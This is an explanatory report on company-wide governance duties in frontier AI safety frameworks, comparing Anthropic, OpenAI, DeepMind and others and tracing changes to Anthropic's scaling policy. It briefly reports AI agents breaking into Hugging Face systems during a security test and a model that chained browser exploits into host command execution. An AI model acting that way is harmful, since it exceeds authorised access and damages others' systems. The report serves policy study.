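# Company-Wide Duties in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks and Codes of Practice

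## Safety frameworks, and how a duty on a company differs from a duty about a model

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The group is small because the work is expensive. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number at five to ten firms in the United States, making systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

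Many of these companies have published a safety framework, which is a policy for managing severe risks from their most capable AI, such as an AI system helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, when no law required one, and eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

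Safety frameworks place duties on the company that writes them as well as setting rules about its models, although people usually describe only the rules about models. Those rules require the developer to add protections when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. The company-wide duties apply even when the company isn't training or releasing a model. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, the company promises to keep a particular officer in post, to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year.

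### How the "if-then" rule works

The core of a framework's rules about models is that if a model can do X, the developer must apply safeguard Y. X is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In biology, a model counts as High once it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards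 "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development.

Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on the model and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report, which matches each plausible path to severe harm with a protection and evidence that the protection works. The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it publicly acknowledges the change, and that it stays more protective than the other developer.

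OpenAI first applied the upper half of this rule in the summer of 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber ability in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. By September 1, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host machine, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had classed the model as Critical. The post also reported that the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI released the model on September 3, and its *Safety overview* (2026) described stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

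The rule changed what the company did, but it is harder to tell how much of the delay it caused. The 2025 framework called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard. OpenAI instead stopped work piece by piece and let training and tests continue where they met the new controls. The threshold was only one of two reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cited an incident, not involving Astra, in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security test. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to harden its research infrastructure. The pause was a response to something that went wrong at the company, and it would have made sense whatever Astra could do.

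Anthropic's version of the rule has loosened. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company dropped that language in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. For each threshold, the current policy has one column of safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt itself and another of safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and the two can differ widely. In places, a commitment to adopt a safeguard once a threshold is reached has become a recommendation for the whole industry, alongside a different plan for Anthropic. For models that could stand in for scarce experts in developing novel chemical or biological weapons, for example, the industry column lists security roughly strong enough to stop theft by state-level attackers,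 while Anthropic's own column lists protections at least as strong as those it already runs, extended to more uses.

### The documents and laws

Three company frameworks recur in the debate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the oldest and reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023, and its second version from April 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, has the same if-then structure; DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels".

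In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act governs providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The EU currently presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice gives the practical detail that the Article leaves out. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), describes the Code as a voluntary tool that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter is the relevant one here. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only that chapter. A company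 that signs is called a Signatory.

Three American states have their own laws on frontier AI safety. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The other two are New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

The companies have started to write separate documents for these legal duties. Anthropic limits its RSP to the risks it ranks highest and handles SB 53 elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices align with California's law and the Code. Readers may therefore need two documents to learn what a company has committed to do, one voluntary and one written with a regulator in mind.

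### Trigger, object, and who answers

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, distinguished the trigger of a regulatory regime, which is the fact that brings its rules into force, from its substance, which is what the rules then require. The trigger can concern a model while the substance concerns a company. For example, a statute might apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, and then regulate how the developer vets its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather the trigger concerned the company too (their sample text covers anyone spending over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development), but they thought combining a model trigger with company-level rules was a sensible halfway step.

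They drew the distinction for whole statutes, but it works as well on single clauses, where it is arguably more useful because these documents change type from one paragraph to the next. Three questions are enough to classify any clause.

A model's capability, the computing power used to train it, or the company's revenue might trigger a duty. Some clauses apply once the company adopts the policy, with no further trigger.

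A duty's object is what it governs once it is in force, either a model or the company's conduct. This is Ball and Ramakrishnan's "substance" applied to a single clause.

The company always answers to the outside world for a duty, because a model cannot owe anybody anything. A duty is therefore not company-wide merely because a company has to carry it out, since every duty in every framework would then qualify. Duties differ in whether the clause also identifies a responsible person or body inside the company, and in whether anyone outside has the power to enforce it.

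This report divides duties mainly by what they are about. A model-level duty is about a particular model, while an entity-level duty is about how the company is run. The company can keep or break an entity-level duty regardless of any one model's properties. A mixed type, the model-triggered company-wide duty, requires something of the whole company when a model has certain properties. When a company's properties instead trigger a duty about a model, that duty is still model-level and needs no separate name. An example is a clause requiring a report on each new model, in a law that covers only companies above a certain revenue.

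In doubtful cases, it helps to ask which promises a developer could still break if it trained and released no models for a year.

### Three clauses, worked through

**Testing before release.** OpenAI puts every covered model through its evaluations before deployment. A planned deployment triggers this duty if it has a plausible chance of crossing a threshold that existing safeguards do not already address. This covers every frontier model meant for outside users, some powerful agents that only staff use, and an older model if OpenAI decides to release its weights (the learned numbers that make the model work). The object of the duty is the model. The Safety Advisory Group is responsible for judging the results, and the chief executive or a delegate is responsible for acting on them. In the frozen year there is nothing to test, so OpenAI cannot breach the duty. This is a model-level duty,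 even though a company decision, such as releasing weights, can trigger it.

**Keeping a responsible officer.** Anthropic commits to maintaining the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a member of staff responsible for implementing the RSP. This duty is entity-level and doesn't depend on any threshold. The officer approves some decisions about models, but also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, and receives reports of possible breaches. If Anthropic left the post empty through the frozen year, it would be in breach from the first day, even if it did nothing with its models. The clause is also unusually clear about who is accountable, because its purpose is to give a specific person that role.

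**Company-wide security triggered by one model.** In the third case, which the usual description of frameworks misses, a property of one model triggers duties covering the company's networks, people and purchasing. When a model reaches High, OpenAI requires a list of security practices. Some concern the model itself, such as strict limits on who may access it, but many apply more widely. Employees must log in with multi-factor authentication from managed devices, and the text does not limit this to employees who work on the dangerous model. OpenAI must also vet its suppliers, keep staff on call around the clock for security incidents, and have outside auditors check its controls. Management is responsible for overseeing the programme.

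This duty applies in the frozen year only if one of the company's models has already reached High. It then applies for as long as the company holds that model, and a lapse in device security is a breach even if nobody has trained or released anything. OpenAI has treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. For a developer that stays at the frontier, a duty of the mixed type soon becomes hard to tell from an entity-level one.

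The difference matters most before a model is declared to have crossed a threshold, because the company itself measures whether it has. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic came to see a perverse incentive in its own earlier policy, because crossing a threshold would trigger very costly safeguards, or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare the threshold crossed. An officer's post that exists from the start doesn't create this incentive, because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

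A single label for the whole EU Code can mislead. CSET (2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, wrote that companies must implement the Code "at the model level". Its point was that developers are unlikely to train a separate model for Europe, so safeguards built for Europe may spread. Much of the safety chapter does apply model by model, requiring a risk assessment and a report for each. But CSET also describes duties on the company itself. Signatories must assign responsibility for risk internally, tell employees about the policy that protects whistleblowers, and not retaliate against staff who take concerns to the authorities. Strictly, these duties are of the mixed type, since they bind only a provider with a model above the computing threshold, but frontier developers passed that threshold long ago.

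### Why the classification matters

Lawmakers are choosing between regulating models and regulating companies. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, after an amendment, at least $100 million in computing costs. Partly in response to that bill, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that frontier rules should cover large developers because some dangers, such as a, poorly guarded research secret or a saboteur on the staff, are not properties of any model.

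The frameworks are the main template for legislation, whether it regulates models or companies. Williams and Freund count SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules among the regulations built on them. If the frameworks contain only rules about models, a law that governs how a developer is run is a new kind of intervention, and its supporters have to justify it as one. But if companies have already written such duties into their frameworks, the law mostly makes existing promises enforceable, and much of the dispute over whether to regulate models or companies becomes a narrower one about what should trigger the duties.

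## Were the frameworks ever only about models?

The frameworks were never only about models, though one came close. Anthropic's first RSP, published in September 2023, created a post for the person responsible, gave the board a role and planned for anonymous reports of breaches. OpenAI wrote standing committees into its first framework three months later. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework came closest to covering only models, but the company added governance bodies within a year.

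### The texts of 2023 and 2024

The first relevant promises came slightly before the frameworks, in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. Most of the commitments concerned models. The companies agreed to have testers attack new models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to publish reports on what the models could do, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any then released.

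One commitment reached further into the company. The seven promised to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, to limit access to staff whose jobs required it, and to run a programme to detect insider threats. The promise was meant to protect a model, but keeping it depended on how each company managed its staff, and a company could break it even in a year when it trained and released nothing. The seven didn't specify who inside each company would be responsible for any of this, or how anyone would check.

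Anthropic (2023) went much further in version 1.0 of the RSP. The policy's best-known part was a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much risk. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomous abilities. Each level came with measures for storing and deploying models. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models advanced faster than it could put those measures in place.

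Anthropic then added eight "procedural commitments", to make sure that the company ran this system properly. It could have broken five of them in a year when it trained and released nothing:

- The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that advises on such changes.
- Contracts with companies that distribute Anthropic's models had to bind them to similar safety measures.
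- Anthropic had to document and test its internal safety procedures.
- A Responsible Scaling Officer had to report to the board and the Trust every quarter on how well the company was carrying out the policy.
- Anthropic had to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training.

Anthropic's promise about finances is perhaps the clearest company-wide duty in the early texts, since no test of a model could show whether the company had kept it.

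Two more of the eight commitments, to publish evaluation results and to pass them to the board and the Trust, are model-level, because without evaluations there are no results to share. The last was a policy for reporting noncompliance that allowed anonymity. Anthropic was inconsistent about when it applied, introducing all eight commitments as applying at every safety level but promising this one only "as part of reaching ASL-3". The reporting channel therefore began as a model-triggered company-wide duty. Although the company could break its policy earlier, staff had no promised way to report a breach until it was ready to handle a more dangerous model.

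The security commitments also covered more than the models themselves. At ASL-2, the level Anthropic was already at, the company committed to reviewing its suppliers, training all employees in security and keeping visitor logs at its offices.

Anthropic was open about all of this, but it emphasized the promise to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, it called the RSP a series of "technical and organizational protocols" and then singled out that promise as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. That was a fair choice, since the pause was the dramatic part, and it probably helps explain why people came to describe the whole document as a rule about models.

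OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, of December 2023, also combined rules about models with duties on the company. Staff scored each model from low to critical in four areas (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy), before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards on, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. A Preparedness team ran the tests and a Safety Advisory Group reviewed them. Leadership made the decisions, which the board could reverse. OpenAI also promised safety drills at least once a year and independent audits of its test results. These bodies worked mostly on models, but OpenAI would have breached the framework by disbanding the group or skipping the yearly drill, even if it had no new model to assess. The framework had no equivalent of Anthropic's planned channel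 for reporting breaches.

DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework was much barer. It consisted of capability thresholds in four areas, a schedule for testing models against them, and graded protections for model weights and deployments. DeepMind did not designate a responsible officer, set up a way for staff to report breaches, or promise a review of its own compliance. In a year without new models, the framework would have required very little of the company. DeepMind may well have had committees for these matters, but it did not include them in its public commitments.

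Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, Google joined fifteen other companies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The core commitments were again about models. The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below those thresholds. But they also agreed to review their internal governance continuously, to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to keeping the commitments, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders played in checking that they followed their frameworks. So by May 2024, a framework with rules only about models no longer met the standard the companies had accepted.

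| Text | Who is responsible | Reporting of breaches by staff | Security across the company | Checks on the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Not specified | None | Insider-threat programme, limits on access to weights | None |
| Anthropic's RSP 1.0, September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Officer; board approves changes | Anonymous reporting, due by ASL-3 | Supplier reviews, staff training, insider-risk programme | Officer's quarterly report to board and Trust |
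| OpenAI's beta framework, December 2023 | Safety Advisory Group, leadership, board | None | Stronger security once a model is high-risk | Independent audits of test results |
| DeepMind's first framework, May 2024 | Not specified | None | Protection of weights, graded by capability | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Each company must assign roles | None | Insider-threat safeguards | Continuous review of internal governance |

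### How the RSP changed

Anthropic had revised the RSP eight times by July 2026. Across those revisions, the rules about models and the duties on the company did not change together.

| Version | Rules about models | Duties on the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safety levels, with a promise to pause | Eight procedural commitments |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Levels become sets of safeguards; longer gap between full evaluations | Reporting channel no longer waits for ASL-3; yearly outside review of compliance |
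| 2.1, March 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI-research threshold split in two | No change listed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | No change listed |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to hold risk to an acceptable level withdrawn | Risk Reports; more recipients for reports of breaches |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research | Clearer use of internal feedback on Risk Reports |
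| 3.2, April 2026 | No change listed | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel weapons; refined updates on individual models | No change listed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Revised threshold for automated AI research | Full Risk Reports go to at least 200 staff, no longer to everyone with regular clearance |

The change to the safety levels in version 2.0 sounds like a minor tidying of terms. In version 1.0, Anthropic had used the safety-level labels for several things. It explained in a footnote that "ASL-3" primarily meant a set of safety measures, but that it was convenient to call a model an "ASL-3 model" if its abilities merited those measures. Elsewhere it wrote of "an ASL-4 lab", applying the level to a whole organisation.

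In version 2.0, Anthropic kept only the first meaning. Each level had a part about deployment and a part about security, and a threshold could require one without the other. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction required both parts of ASL-3. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic required at least the security part. Anthropic said it made the change so that it could match safeguards to specific abilities instead of sorting models into broad classes.

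One effect was to distinguish more clearly between what triggers a duty and what the duty applies to. The trigger is still what a model can do. But once "ASL-3" refers to a set of safeguards, asking whether Anthropic meets ASL-3 means asking about the company, particularly its monitoring, access controls and audits.

Version 2.0 also expanded the company-wide part. Anthropic promised an anonymous reporting channel that was not tied to any threshold, protection from retaliation for staff who used it, and emergency drills. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise an employer, to stop staff from raising safety concerns. Anthropic replaced its promise about finances with a much weaker one, to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses.

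At the same time, on a page recording changes to the policy, Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls in its compliance with version 1.0. All of them concerned the testing of models, where the policy made its most precise promises. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls had created minimal risk at most. It resolved to track its compliance better, but it also relaxed the rules, for example by lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

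### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic publicly cited competition as its reason for dropping its promise of adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (reprinted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*).

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he maintains that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. The aims, none of which needed an ironclad promise, were to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators might later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

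Much of Karnofsky's case is about feasibility. Many people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached its higher thresholds. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something equivalent.

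Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical misuse was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time unable to show either, and doubts that one company pausing alone during that time would persuade anyone. He thinks governments would more likely see the pause as a false alarm.

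One of Karnofsky's observations about security bears on the division between models and companies. The old policy focused attention on stopping the theft of model weights, and Karnofsky worries that Anthropic therefore underinvested in "unsexy" work, the many small improvements that make a company harder to attack in general. If so, a rule written around the model distorted a security programme that had to protect the whole company.

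The other is about what it took to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. This was written as a model-level duty, but to meet it, engineers had to build filters into the systems that serve customers, other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and outside partners had to run the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, so the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved to coordinate the work. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the RSP, though he is unsure that the result was worth all the effort. This is one insider's account, but it suggests that the rules about models worked partly through company-wide duties.

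Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credited the company with announcing the change before it had to act on it, but argued that people had relied on the old commitment and that future promises would be harder to believe. Mowshowitz quotes an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked a sceptic and insisted that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

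Habryka agrees with Anthropic's defenders that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it. But he thinks the company should still face consequences for having made the promise. The defenders answer that it never promised so much, since it had always reserved the right to change course if rivals did not hold back.

The texts support the critics on this point, at least for the first year, so someone who relied on Anthropic's policy in 2023 has a stronger complaint than someone who first read it in 2025. In version 1.0 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It also wrote, in a footnote on measuring risk, that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. In a footnote to version 2.0, it added a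 broader exception, saying that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Williams and Freund describe the same change, and say that the exception is one reason the loss of the pause worries them less than it worries others.

Version 3.0 went further than either exception. Anthropic feared a situation in which it paused while careless rivals continued. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but changed the policy in advance.

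### What happened to the governance duties

Anthropic kept most of its company-wide duties in version 3.0 and strengthened several. Staff can now send a report of noncompliance to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board hears about such reports every quarter, whether or not an investigation confirms them. If a Risk Report relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and the Trust must now approve it, in addition to the chief executive and the officer. Version 3.2, two months later, gave the Trust the right to demand an outside review.

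In a second post, on the details of the new text, Mowshowitz noted that it also dropped two commitments without replacing them: the emergency exercises and the promise to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2. He regretted that the text no longer had any mechanism for keeping the company able to pause, of which the 2023 promise about finances had been the best example.

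The governance duties most likely fared better because they require few resources and don't depend on competitors. A company doesn't fall behind its rivals by keeping a reporting channel open when they don't. Karnofsky's worry about committing to specific safeguards years ahead, before anyone knows which ones will be useful, also applies less here, because a board can receive quarterly reports whatever the next model can do. Williams and Freund seem to reason along these lines when they suggest that Anthropic could have added more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

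But most of these duties exist to make the company follow its policy, so they can enforce only what the policy requires, and at the higher thresholds it now requires less. The yearly outside review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was safe. Mowshowitz's sharpest complaint is that version 3.0 has no gate before release. That is slightly too strong, given the board's new role and a promise to delay development if Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead over everyone else.

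Anthropic has since adjusted both halves. In version 3.1 it stated explicitly that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it to. In version 3.4 it limited access to completely unredacted Risk Reports to a smaller group of staff, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material.

### The other developers

The other large developers had moved towards the same mixture by 2025. In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI kept the Safety Advisory Group and added a way for employees to raise concerns about violations. DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025 and made internal councils responsible for approving responses when a model reaches a threshold. One of the councils would also periodically review how the company was implementing the framework. These changes removed the main difference between DeepMind's original framework and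 the others.

Microsoft and Meta published their first frameworks in the same month. Microsoft relied on processes it already had. Executive officers or their delegates make decisions about risky models, and employees can report concerns through the company's ordinary channels, anonymously if they wish. Meta's framework was closer to DeepMind's original. Most of it set out how the company would judge whether a model could enable a catastrophic outcome, and the company-wide part was little more than a review process led by senior staff.

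xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 is an odd case. Its rules about models were unusually numerical. One, for example, set a ceiling on how often a model may answer requests for dangerous information. But xAI also said that it would assign an owner to each major risk and let employees report failures to follow the framework without fear of retaliation. A company can evidently write both kinds of duty without having a long institutional history behind it, though a sentence in a framework is weak evidence that a working channel exists.

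### Surveys of the frameworks

Several groups have compared the frameworks systematically. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, looked for precedents for the sixteen safety and security commitments in the third draft of the EU Code. They searched the frameworks, model reports and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages that matched each measure, and for most measures they found relevant passages from at least five companies. Since the draft included duties on governance as well as on models, this is decent evidence that the Code's drafters were often working with existing material. The survey did not test whether the companies had done what they wrote.

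Existing wording can also lack detail. In a later study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Most of the gaps that the study identified as nearly universal were outside governance. Companies did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate, did not specify which capabilities would make them pause development, and had no systematic way to look for unknown risks.

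METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* collects the features that recur across the policies and quotes the relevant passages, but doesn't give grades. METR has updated it several times, and by the end of 2025 it covered twelve companies. Most of its headings concern models: capability thresholds, the protection of weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting, and the timing and thoroughness of evaluations. Accountability and policy updates also have their own headings. Company-wide duties were therefore common enough to count as a standard feature, but they took up a modest share of the typical policy.

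The AI Safety Index allows a direct comparison of governance with model evaluation. It is produced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, which has experts grade the companies. The July 2025 edition graded seven developers on governance and accountability separately from risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, which came first overall with a C+, did better on governance than on risk assessment, while the reverse was true of Google DeepMind. The governance grade also covered matters that a safety framework need not mention, such as a company's legal structure, so a high grade partly reflects how the founders set up the firm.

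## Responsible officers, safety committees and boards

The large developers' frameworks all make someone inside the company responsible for the risks of dangerous models. They differ in how clearly they identify the people who decide and in whether anyone else can veto their decisions. Anthropic has put the most detail in writing.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic lists six duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer:

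- proposing updates to the policy when needed
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
- receiving and addressing reports of possible breaches
- making judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies

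Only the second duty is about particular models. The contract reviews matter because a partner that offered Anthropic's models under looser rules could undo Anthropic's own safeguards. The last duty is important because the current policy relies on phrases such as "strong argument" and "significantly more capable" where earlier versions had lists of controls, so whoever interprets those phrases decides much of what the policy requires.

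The officer's most formal decision is whether to approve a Risk Report, Anthropic's periodic assessment of the dangers of its models. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by the company's model Claude of the section on whether Anthropic's models might act against their developers' intentions.

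The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the RSO. Together they decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for plans to develop or deploy models. They then send their decision, the report and the staff's comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board. Directors and trustees can therefore read objections that the two executives chose not to act on.

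The board therefore ordinarily hears about the decision after the executives have made it. It may hear some time after a release, because Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with each new model. Between reports, Anthropic can release a model on the officer's approval. If the model is significantly more capable than any the company has already analysed, the company must publish an analysis of its risks, but the policy doesn't require the board to approve it.

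Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report themselves only when it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky. The extra approval makes sense because a company under competitive pressure will find this argument especially tempting. But Anthropic judges how large a role the argument plays, so its executives have a reason to rely on other arguments instead.

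The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The trustees can object to a weaker policy but cannot veto it, and their main power is over who sits on the board.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this legal form lets directors weigh shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated mission and the interests of people it affects. Directors can put safety ahead of profit but are not required to, and shareholders normally choose the directors.

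The Trust is meant to change who chooses Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in it. They hold Class T stock, which carries no right to profits but lets them elect and remove directors. The number of directors they could elect was to grow as Anthropic aged and raised money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, the Trust's directors will make up a majority of the board's authorised members.

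A majority of authorised seats may not be a majority of sitting directors, because seats can be empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), describes the board in early October 2026, before the share sale. The Trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie.

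The Trust was short of a member as well. Later that month Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
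- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

These are respected people with little obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. But their careers were mostly in global health, national security, central banking and physics, so they probably rely on others for technical judgements about AI. Their right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and to approve the reviewers, is therefore more valuable than it might seem.

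In its S-1 filing, Anthropic also said it would issue a special share to a company owned by its seven co-founders, just before completing the share sale. This share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The arrangement gives control to the founders and the Trust, and leaves ordinary investors with little say over safety or other matters.

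Outsiders can't fully judge how secure the Trust's position is, because Anthropic has not published the agreement that governs it. loops presumes that some large majority of shareholders could dissolve the Trust. If so, the Trust's security would depend heavily on whether the founders' special share counts towards that majority.

A board may also be unable to use its powers in a crisis. OpenAI's board had clear legal authority when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Most of the staff then threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. Anthropic's trustees could replace directors who approved a reckless release, but they too would need the staff and the main investors to accept the result.

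### Who decides at the other developers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can advise on decisions but can't veto them. The chief executive or a designee makes the decisions, and only the board can reverse them. In its first framework, OpenAI stated that its leaders could decide without the group's participation, so the group couldn't block a release by withholding its advice.

OpenAI's board does much of its oversight through a Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, so he would have helped oversee his own decisions. That September, OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI also announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Anthropic's policy does not give its board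 an equivalent power, although a Delaware board can instruct executives whether or not a safety framework says so.

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council may approve the company's response when a model reaches a threshold. DeepMind did not say which council would act in a given case or describe any appeal. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews the framework, so the same people may review a response they approved.

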